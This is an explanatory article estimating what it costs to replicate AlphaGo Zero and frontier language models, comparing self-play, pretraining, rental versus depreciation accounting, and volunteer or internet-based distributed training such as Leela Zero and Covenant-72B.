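# The compute cost of replicating AlphaGo Zero and of replicating frontier language models

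## What counts as replication, and how its cost is measured

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented it in October 2017. Earlier AlphaGo programs had learned from records of human games before they beat professional players, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 out of 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

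DeepMind could draw on a very large company's supply of chips, but within about two years outsiders with far fewer resources had trained programs of the same class. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the same question on a larger scale, which is how much a developer must pay to reach a level of ability that another has already reached. The answer depends on what counts as reaching that level and which costs are included.

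### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates who will win. Before training, the parameters are random, so the outputs are useless.

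The search uses the network to look ahead. In the training run that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe first, the program made 1,600 playouts before every move. Each playout starts from the position on the board and walks down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions already examined beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried:

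U = k × P × √(visits to all moves from the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and the constant k sets how widely the search explores. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. After the last playout, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and these probabilities are usually much better than the network's. In DeepMind's tournament, the final network was rated 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of just 200 points means that the stronger player wins three games in four.

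Training exploits this difference. The program plays complete games against itself, searches before each move, and stores for every position the search's probabilities π and the eventual winner z. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

so that the network's forecast v moves towards the real result, and its move probabilities p towards those of the search. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters. With a better network the next search is stronger, and the stronger search gives the network something better to imitate. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain in each round as small; the strength comes from repeating the round many times. DeepMind also tested a new version of the network after every 1,000 training steps. It took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best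 version so far.

Almost all of the computation goes into playing the games. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, which required about 1.6 trillion network evaluations, assuming an illustrative 200 moves per game. Retraining used only 1.4 billion positions, in 700,000 batches of 2,048, and learning from a position takes just a few times as much computation as evaluating it.

DeepMind then trained a second, stronger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, with 29 million games and a network twice as deep. This version reached 5,185 Elo. It took about twelve times the computation of the first run, because it used six times as many games and each evaluation took roughly double the work. Anyone quoting a price for "AlphaGo Zero" therefore has to say which run they mean.

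### How a language model is made

A language model is also a neural network, but it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the network, which predicts the probabilities of the next token at each point, and they adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that follows in the text. The text exists before training starts, so nobody has to generate it by playing, and the amount of computation is easy to predict. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The result is in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

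*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one such model, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁴ FLOP by the approximation. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code and one to teach the model to handle long documents. The three stages took about 47 days.

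Post-training took another nine. The team trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. As in self-play, much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the data the model learns from. The team also ran post-training stages several times with different settings, because it is hard to predict from theory which will work.

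### Three things that go by the name of replication

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, provides an example of each. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, and Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts it as the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, after 23 months. DeepMind had already developed a better model, Gopher, through its own research seven months after GPT-3's publication. Once Meta had released OPT-175B, other groups could get a model of GPT-3's class by obtaining a copy. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, that release changed the usual route to such a model from incremental research, which is how most groups with access to the weights had got there before, to somebody replicating a model and publishing it.

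A follower can repeat a published recipe, reach the same performance by any recipe, or copy the finished weights. The first two require a training run. Copying requires only storage and the machines to run the model, and "replication" from here on excludes it. This distinction is easy to miss because developers call models "open" in two senses. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, but to train it again they would also need its training data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore separate open-weight models from fully open ones such as Olmo 3, for which they released the data, the code and the intermediate versions.

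Some followers do both, training their own model partly on text that a leader's model has written. The leader has then already paid for some of what the follower's model learns. This also happens within companies. DeepSeek-V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the cost given for V3 does not include R1's training.

Replication also requires a way to measure "the same level". In Go, the natural measure is a match. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, reports in *AutoGo* that his best program wins 77 per cent of its games against a recent release of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. But DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders can't test their programs against it, and Jang was not certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. Language models are compared on a set of tests. Willison (2026)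 quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched the combined score of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on 22 tests, using a newer recipe and about $73 of rented computing. Two models with equal scores on these tests may still differ on others, so a claim of replication is weaker for a general model than for a program that only plays Go.

### From computation to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation into money with this formula:

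dollars = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed according to its maker. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the terms before the price give the number of chip-hours.

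A hypothetical run of 1.8 × 10²² FLOP might use chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100. At 50 per cent utilisation, one chip performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs 10,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $20,000. At 25 per cent utilisation, the same run costs $40,000.

The formula can be checked against Olmo 3's reported training time. With the model's 41 per cent utilisation and the H100's actual peak, the formula gives about 720,000 chip-hours for pretraining, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The durations the team reports total roughly 980,000 chip-hours because they include time lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems. Ettinger and colleagues put the model's cost at $2.75 million because they price the whole 1,024-chip cluster for all 56 days, including post-training and evaluation.

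Low utilisation can affect cost more than any of these factors. Training the model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and about 250,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100s, and cost €500,000. Those figures imply a utilisation of about 20 per cent. At Olmo 3's utilisation, training would have cost half as much.

Outsiders who estimate a company's costs usually know neither the chips' utilisation nor their hourly price. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Even when the FLOP count is known exactly, the highest cost estimate from these ranges is almost five times the lowest.

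### Four bills for the same run

The formula gives a rental bill for one run. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as newer ones offer more computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of about 28 per cent a year and charge the run with its share:

value used up ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 is the yearly loss in powers of ten. With electricity added, the result for frontier models averages about half the rental bill. But someone must first buy the cluster, which costs ten to a hundred times the value that a single run uses up. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the estimates are $800 million to buy the cluster and $40 million for the value used up.

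Total development cost is a broader measure still. It includes experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, which Cottier and colleagues estimate bring the computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. It also includes the cost of researchers and engineers, which made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total for the four models in their study.

Suppose the invented run used ten chips for 1,000 hours, and that each chip cost $30,000 with its share of servers and networking and drew one kilowatt at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The four bills are then:

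| Bill | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | 10,000 chip-hours × $2 | $20,000 |
| Hardware value used up, plus energy | $11,000 + $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Purchase of the cluster | 10 chips × $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Total development | 22,000 chip-hours × $2, plus staff | $44,000 plus staff |

Meta's replication of GPT-3 shows a similar spread. The team logged 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' methods give $1.5 million for that run at cloud prices and $0.7 million for depreciation and energy. The team put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

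Total development is the hardest of the four to estimate. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of research and development spending on computation at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Total spending was therefore about four to ten times the spending on final runs, well above the median multiple of 2.2. Part of the difference arises because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases. A follower might spend less, since it can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it.

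Go programs also have development costs. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with a network from a preliminary run, then tuned it again before the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run. A price for the three-day or 40-day run alone excludes this earlier work. Similarly, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a rental price of $5.576 million for the official run, excluding earlier research and experiments.

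A comparison between Go and language models must measure cost the same way on both sides. In the table, switching from value used up to purchase price multiplies the cost by 25 for the same computation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, Jang compares DeepMind's "millions of dollars of research and compute" with "a few thousand dollars of rented compute" today, which sets a team's whole development effort against the rent for a run. Karpathy's comparison is sounder, because his $43,000 for the original GPT-2 and his $73 for the new model are both rental prices for a single run. AlphaGo Zero ran on TPUs, chips that Google designs for its own use and rents out but does not sell, so the only market price is the rent. The language-model figure compared with it must therefore also be the rent for a final run.

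## What AlphaGo Zero's training would have cost an outsider

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" does not give the number of machines that played AlphaGo Zero's training games. Since those games took almost all of the computation, outsiders had to estimate the cost of training from the number of games and the time per move. Several people tried within six months of the paper's publication. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because they made different assumptions about the chips, their price, and which of the two training runs to count.

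### Huang's $35 million

Dan Huang (2018), in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, began with the three-day run. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games in 72 hours at about 0.4 seconds per move, and Huang assumed an average of 211 moves per game. One machine has time for only 648,000 moves in three days, while the games contain about a billion, so many machines must have played at once:

machines = 4,900,000 × 211 × 0.4 s / (72 × 3,600 s) ≈ 1,595

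Huang assumed that each machine had four TPUs, for a total of 6,380 TPUs and about 460,000 TPU-hours. He multiplied the hours by $6.50, the price per TPU-hour he found on Google's cloud service in March 2018, and estimated a cost of $2,986,822.

The network in the forty-day run had twice as many layers, so Huang assumed that each move took twice as long, or 0.8 seconds:

TPU-hours = 29,000,000 × 211 × 0.8 s × 4 / 3,600 s ≈ 5.44 million

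At the same price, the forty-day run would cost $35,354,222. Huang describes about $35 million as the cost of replicating the experiments in the paper, but both runs together would cost $38.3 million. The two runs are easy to confuse. For example, a 2026 comparison of Go programs lists AlphaGo Zero at 464,000 TPU-hours, based on Huang's calculation. That figure is for the three-day run, but AlphaGo Zero's well-known rating of 5,185 Elo comes from the forty-day run.

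### One TPU or four

The weakest step in the calculation is Huang's assumption that each self-play machine had four TPUs. Silver and colleagues mention a machine with four TPUs when they describe AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis*, a December 2017 post on the blog Modern Descartes, makes a similar calculation with one TPU per search. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, take 500 million seconds, or about 6,000 days, so finishing in three days requires about 2,000 TPUs. The blogger adds that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo Zero's developers, confirmed this number.

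Figures for AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, support the same conclusion. AlphaZero learns chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with nearly the same method, and DeepMind did publish the number of chips it used. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. Each move took 800 playouts and 0.2 seconds, the same speed as AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 playouts in 0.4 seconds.

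Dividing the chip time by the number of games gives 29 TPU-seconds per game. That is enough for 146 moves with one TPU per search but only 36 with four, and a game of Go usually lasts a couple of hundred moves. Even 146 is a little low, but the program resigns games it has clearly lost, and DeepMind probably rounded the 0.2 seconds per move. One TPU per search is therefore much more likely for AlphaZero, and probably for AlphaGo Zero too. On that assumption, Huang's bills fall to a quarter, about $750,000 for the three-day run and $8.8 million for the forty-day one.

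### What the rent measures

The $6.50 price is also for different hardware. Google charged it for a "Cloud TPU", a board with four second-generation chips, while AlphaGo Zero played on first-generation chips, which Google kept for its own use. Huang therefore priced each older chip at the rent of a newer four-chip board. The board's peak speed was roughly double that of one older chip, so an outsider renting boards might have paid even less, though peak speeds are only a rough guide to how fast a Go program runs.

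DeepMind itself would not have paid a customer's price, which Huang points out probably includes a healthy margin for Google. His estimate also leaves out researchers' salaries. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, treats cloud prices as an upper bound because of this margin in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The study instead spreads the purchase price of the hardware over two years of use and charges each training run for its share. The most expensive of its 124 systems, which include AlphaGo Zero, is Minerva, a Google language model from 2022, at $3.27 million. The study's estimate for AlphaGo Zero must therefore be lower than that, and less than a tenth of Huang's figure. Epoch AI used the average price trend of graphics processors (GPUs) rather than any price for TPUs, and warns that true costs could be several times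 higher or lower.

### 1,700 years on one graphics card

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a programmer of chess and Go software, asked a more practical question two days after the paper came out. He wanted to know how long the training would take on hardware that he could buy. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, rebuilt the larger network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for gamers. The card needed 9.3 seconds for the 1,600 evaluations behind a single move. With 200 moves per game and 29 million games:

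9.3 s × 200 × 29,000,000 ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto asked his readers to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100. He had at first expected about seven years, because the paper mentions 64 GPUs running for 40 days, but those GPUs only trained the network on finished games. His card could easily have done that part, producing a new version of the network every 4.5 hours. But it would then have taken eight and a half days to play the 400 test games that DeepMind used to decide whether to adopt each version.

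Pascutto's 1,700 years and Huang's $35 million are estimates for the same run, and they are closer than they look. If one TPU makes a move with the larger network in 0.8 seconds, it is nearly 12 times as fast as Pascutto's card, so his 1,700 card-years would be about 147 TPU-years. Huang's method with one TPU per search gives 155 TPU-years, slightly more because his estimate uses longer games.

Converting between chips this way is risky without a measurement like Pascutto's. In *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*, a December 2017 thread on a chess programming forum, a user called Milos estimated that 12 hours on 5,000 TPUs would take about 1,000 years on a GTX 1080. Rémi Coulom, a pioneer of the tree search that Go programs use, estimated 34 years for the same run. The estimates differ because Milos counted a TPU as 150 cards and Coulom counted it as five. Milos defended his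 number by comparing the TPU's 92 trillion operations per second with 0.3 trillion for the card, but 0.3 trillion is about the card's speed in double precision, a slow, very exact arithmetic that a Go network doesn't need.

People on the mailing list suggested ways to reduce the computation. Using half as many layers, each half as wide, would cut it by a factor of about eight. Pascutto thought that 400 playouts per move might be enough instead of 1,600, which would bring the total reduction to a factor of 32. He expected the program to be weaker at first, but its games could still be used to train a larger network later. He soon started a volunteer project, Leela Zero, along these lines.

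### Three bills for AlphaZero

AlphaZero's training cost should be easier to estimate because DeepMind published the number of TPUs, but sources differ on how much compute its Go training took. The 2017 preprint gives 34 hours on 5,000 self-play TPUs, or 19 TPU-years. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the version published in *Science* in December 2018, gives 13 days on the same number, or 178 TPU-years. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) used a figure of 41 TPU-years when comparing AlphaZero with his own program, KataGo, which took much less compute to train. That figure would be three days on 5,000 TPUs, which matches neither of DeepMind's durations.

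The table lists these runs in the same units. The last column uses Huang's $6.50 for every run, so it is better for comparing the runs than for judging what anyone would have paid.

| Run | TPU-hours | TPU-years | Rent at $6.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days, one TPU per search | 115,000 | 13 | $0.75 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days, four TPUs per search (Huang) | 460,000 | 52 | $3.0 million |
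| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, one TPU per search | 1.36 million | 155 | $8.8 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, four TPUs per search (Huang) | 5.44 million | 621 | $35.4 million |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours (preprint) | 170,000 | 19 | $1.1 million |
| AlphaZero, as counted by Wu | 359,000 | 41 | $2.3 million |
| AlphaZero, 13 days (*Science*) | 1.56 million | 178 | $10.1 million |

The longer AlphaZero run did not obviously produce a stronger player. The 34-hour version won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the 13-day version, which used about nine times the chip time, won 61 per cent. The two matches had different time limits, so the comparison is rough. An outsider aiming for a weaker player could also have stopped much earlier. In the preprint, AlphaZero took eight hours, or 40,000 TPU-hours, to overtake the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. In the *Science* run it took 30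 hours, or 150,000 TPU-hours.

### The same run in FLOP

Counting arithmetic avoids the questions about chips and prices altogether. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has 20 blocks with two large layers each. Every layer computes 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, and each of these numbers combines 3 × 3 × 256 numbers from the layer before, with one multiplication and one addition apiece. One evaluation of a position therefore takes about

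2 × 361 × 256 × (3 × 3 × 256) × 40 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The three-day run comes to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, based on 4.9 million games, 211 moves per game and 1,600 evaluations per move. The forty-day run comes to about twelve times as much, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI names AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as anything before them. By the count above, only the forty-day run passes that mark. No other model came near this scale until 2020, when Google published the language model Meena. GPT-3 followed later that year. The term "FLOP" is slightly imprecise for AlphaGo Zero, because first-generation TPUs calculate with integers. For older models of this kind, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts integer operations instead.

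The FLOP count provides another check on the number of TPUs. A search with 1,600 evaluations in 0.4 seconds performs about 68 trillion operations per second. A single TPU could have run at that rate, although it is high for a chip with a peak of 92 trillion.

### Facebook's replication by brute force

Facebook's AI research group, FAIR, had enough hardware to repeat the training at close to full scale. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) followed AlphaZero's training method for Go, but used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs instead of 5,000 TPUs to play the games, and eight more GPUs to train the network. The run lasted about 16 days and produced 20 million games, compared with 21 million in AlphaZero's preprint. The network was the same size as the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

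DeepMind had not published every training setting, including the value of the search's exploration constant, for which the team chose 1.5. The team also didn't know how many past games AlphaZero kept for training, so it used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000. It chose 1,600 playouts per move, as in AlphaGo Zero, rather than AlphaZero's 800, which roughly doubled the work in each game.

The team tested a prototype from April 2018 by paying four of the world's top 30 professionals to play against it. The program ran on one V100 with 50 seconds per move, while the humans had unlimited time, and it won all 20 games. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, by 980 games to 18. The developers had changed the code while the prototype was training, so nobody could reproduce it. The 16-day run was a second attempt with a fixed procedure. Its final model is about 150 Elo stronger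 than the prototype and should win about seven in ten games against it.

Tian and colleagues call the result "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, which they could not play against. The claim is reasonable given the score against the professionals. However, it applies to the class of program that DeepMind trained in three days, so ELF OpenGo is not evidence that anyone had matched the forty-day version.

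Facebook released far more of its work than DeepMind did. According to a timeline from FAIR, it released the code and the prototype model on 2 May 2018, less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. In 2019 it added the final model, all 20 million games, 1,500 intermediate models and a Windows version for Go players to practice with. From then on, anyone who only wanted a superhuman Go program could download one.

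Wu puts the computation at 74 GPU-years. He counts 13 to 14 days of training rather than the full 16, because the team took its final model from before the end of the run. The program was already superhuman after nine days, or 49 GPU-years. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, 74 GPU-years would cost $1.3 million. The prototype, the many shorter experiments and the team's salaries would be extra.

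ELF OpenGo can also be used to estimate the cost of training AlphaGo Zero on chips that outsiders could get. Facebook's system used about 0.04 GPU-hours per game. At that rate, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would take about 188,000 V100-hours, or $380,000 at the same $2 an hour. The forty-day run, which used a larger network, would take 2.2 million hours and cost about $4.5 million. These estimates assume that the outsider already has software as efficient as Facebook's and gets the settings right on the first try. They also assume access to a very large cluster, since even the three-day run would take 21 years on a single V100.

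## Training on volunteers' computers, for Go and for language models

In 2017, someone with one graphics card instead of a cluster like Facebook's would have needed about 1,700 years to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training. Pascutto decided to spread the work over many people's cards. On 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's paper, he released Leela Zero, a free program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero's design. It came without a trained network to guide its search, so volunteers had to supply the computation to train one.

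### How Leela Zero worked

A volunteer needed a PC with a graphics card and a small client program. According to the Leela Zero project page, the client connected to the server and played games in the background with the current network. After each game it sent back a record of every position, with the stones on the board, the search's probabilities and the eventual winner. The project trained new networks on these games and tested them in matches against the current one. When a new network won, the clients downloaded it and used it for the next games. Pascutto had suggested shortening the tests with a statistical method that ends a match once the result is clear, instead of always playing 400 games.

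He had expected about ten volunteers, or 80 with a lot of luck, but usually more than 500 clients were connected. Even so, 500 cards like Pascutto's, running day and night, would have needed 3.4 years to repeat the forty-day run at full size. The project therefore started with small networks. These play badly, but so does any network at the start of training, and one with 6 blocks and 128 channels (numbers computed for each point on the board) needs only about a thirteenth of the arithmetic of one with 20 blocks and 256 channels. The project's first network, from November 2017, had a single layer with eight channels. Its last, from February 2021, had 40 blocks with 256 channels and 47 million parameters, like the network in DeepMind's forty-day run. The client read the network's size from the downloaded file, so volunteers could move to a larger network without a redesign of the program.

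Leela Zero also corrected a small flaw in DeepMind's design. AlphaGo Zero's network received a grid filled with ones when Black was to move and with zeros when White was. The network treated the area beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so it could detect the edge more easily when playing Black than when playing White. Leela Zero used two grids, one for each colour, which made the edge equally easy to detect for both.

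In April 2018, six months after its release, Leela Zero finished third in an international tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou, China. It was still much weaker than Facebook's ELF OpenGo prototype, which won almost every game against it at around the same time. After Facebook released the prototype, Leela Zero also trained on games played with ELF's networks. Volunteers had achieved the earlier results by themselves, but Leela Zero's later strength depended partly on computation that Facebook had paid for.

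Leela Zero's server closed in February 2021, and its website now sends visitors to KataGo, which was trained with about a tenth as much computation. Volunteers have continued KataGo's training from where its developer's own run ended in June 2020. The KataGo training site was still adding stronger networks in April 2026.

The same approach worked for chess. Gary Linscott adapted Pascutto's code into Leela Chess Zero, which appeared in January 2018. A post on the Leela Chess Zero blog from that October reports 500 to 600 contributors at the peak and about 150 by then, who still produced 600,000 games a day. At that rate they would take 73 days to match the 44 million games used to train AlphaZero's chess program. But the work was very unevenly divided. Two contributors, with hardware such as 100 Nvidia V100s, had at times added one or two million games a day, more than all the others combined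 were producing in October. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) reports that the program passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess in 2020, using only its community's resources. Reaching that strength took more than two years, compared with hours for DeepMind's run.

### Why games are easy to share out

A self-play game depends only on the rules and the network that plays it, so two volunteers' computers can play at the same time without exchanging anything. A slow computer contributes fewer games, and if a volunteer switches off their computer in the middle of a game, the project loses only that game.

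The files are also small. A Go network with 20 blocks and 256 channels has about 24 million parameters. At two bytes each, that is less than 50 MB, which takes about four seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. The client only needs a new copy when the project adopts a new network. A single game with the 40-block network would take Pascutto's card half an hour to play, and the record of that game is roughly a megabyte or less.

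Only the retraining has to happen in one place, and it takes a small part of the computation. In AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, playing the games took nearly 400 times as much computation as retraining, assuming that learning from a position takes three times as much as evaluating it.

Pretraining a language model is much harder to divide. Each chip takes a share of the text and calculates how every parameter should change to predict that text better. This set of changes, the gradient, is only valid for the current parameters, so the chips have to average their gradients and update the model before they can start the next batch. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. Sending that once over the volunteer's 100-megabit connection would take about 44 hours, and the chips have to exchange this much for every update.

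Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and went through about 235,000 updates. It assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second and 32 bits per parameter, sent once in each direction:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

8 days × 235,000 updates ≈ 5,000 years

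Pascutto's figure of 1,700 years was for computation, so 500 similar cards would cut it to 3.4 years. The 5,000 years, by contrast, are spent waiting for data, and more volunteers would not make each person's connection faster.

### A language model small enough for volunteers

Volunteers have nevertheless trained a language model together in the ordinary way. For *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) recruited 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a model for Bengali, which had more than 230 million native speakers but few models at the time. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 active at once, and the researchers added 16 rented GPUs. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on a server with eight V100s.

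The team used very large batches so that the devices could communicate less often. Each device processed text at its own pace until the group had processed enough for one update, and then the devices averaged their gradients. This is the same calculation as large-batch training in a data centre, so the slow connections did not make the model worse. The model scored slightly better than XLM-R, a much larger multilingual model, at classifying news articles, and slightly worse at finding names in text.

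This worked mainly because the model had only 17 million parameters, fewer than the Go network above. The model used the same parameters in several layers, so each device did a lot of computation for every number it sent. Even so, the average volunteer's device used almost 7 GB of network traffic an hour. Failures were also more serious than in Leela Zero. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, someone has a network problem during most updates. They had to average gradients in small groups so that one failure didn't spoil the update for everyone.

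### Sending less, and less often

Larger models need a method that exchanges less data. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each participant starts with the same parameters θ and trains alone for H steps. Participant r then has its own version of the model, θᵣ. All the participants share their total changes, average them, and start the next round from the same new model:

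Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

new θ = θ − α × average of all Δᵣ

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the participants' models. With H = 500, the participants exchange data only once every 500 steps, and the DiLoCo researchers found that this reduced performance only slightly.

However, the loss grows with the number of participants, because their models diverge while training separately. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it suggests that a very large number of small machines would waste most of their computation.

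Participants can also compress what they send. Covenant-72B, a language model from 2026 with 72 billion parameters, provides a good example. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Every number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. Compared with sending all the numbers at 32 bits, the saving is:

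(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each participant kept the changes it had not sent and added them to later rounds, so that small but consistent changes were not lost.

At this level of compression, an update to a trillion-parameter model shrinks to about 27 GB, and the upload time falls from 44 hours to 36 minutes. But in Covenant's system, each participant also has to download everyone else's update. With 20 participants, the downloads would take more than 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. For Covenant-72B, each update was about 2 GB, so a participant had to download up to 37 GB per round. The paper gives a download limit of 500 "Mb/s" and an average communication time of 70 seconds. The downloads would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, so the unit is probably meant to be megabytes. The system worked over the ordinary internet, but with connections much faster than most homes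 have.

### The largest runs

Covenant-72B used more computation than any other completed pretraining run over the internet. The table compares it with two earlier attempts and with two models trained in data centres. The FLOP figures are estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Lidin and colleagues measured the MMLU scores in the table.

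| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

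Covenant-72B took about one and a half times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run. It performs roughly as well as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, although Llama 2 is better on several tests. The two models' datasets and training recipes differ too much for the comparison to show exactly how much the slow connections reduced quality. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

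Leela Zero relied on volunteers, but this run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work. Anyone could join without permission, but participants were expected to bring at least a server with eight Nvidia B200s, which costs about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of about 17 in each round.

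Because strangers could join for money, the developers needed a way to detect bad or fake work. They tested samples of the updates to see whether each improved the model's predictions. They also assigned each participant its own share of the text. If a participant's update improved predictions more on other text than on that share, the participant had probably copied someone else's work or skipped the training, and it received a negative score. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and the system used 16.9 of them, discarding almost a third of the work.

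Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 1.1 trillion tokens required about 93,000 contributions of 21 minutes each, or 33,000 server-hours. Renting the servers at $50 an hour would have cost roughly $1.6 million, or about $2.4 million including the discarded work. Olmo 3 took about twice as much computation and cost $2.75 million, including post-training. Training over the internet therefore doesn't seem to have been cheaper, but it divided the cost among many participants, none of whom needed a large cluster.

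The entry requirement is high because every participant has to hold the whole model. Cruz's system instead splits the model's layers between machines, so that each needs only one GPU and passes its intermediate results to the next. In 2026 his team used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older A100s in five American data centres. Training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of the same chips in one place. But the test lasted only two days, covered 1.1 billion tokens and used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that pace, training on as much text as Covenant-72B would take more than five years. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a test with a larger model, which had 176 billion parameters and ran on four machines.

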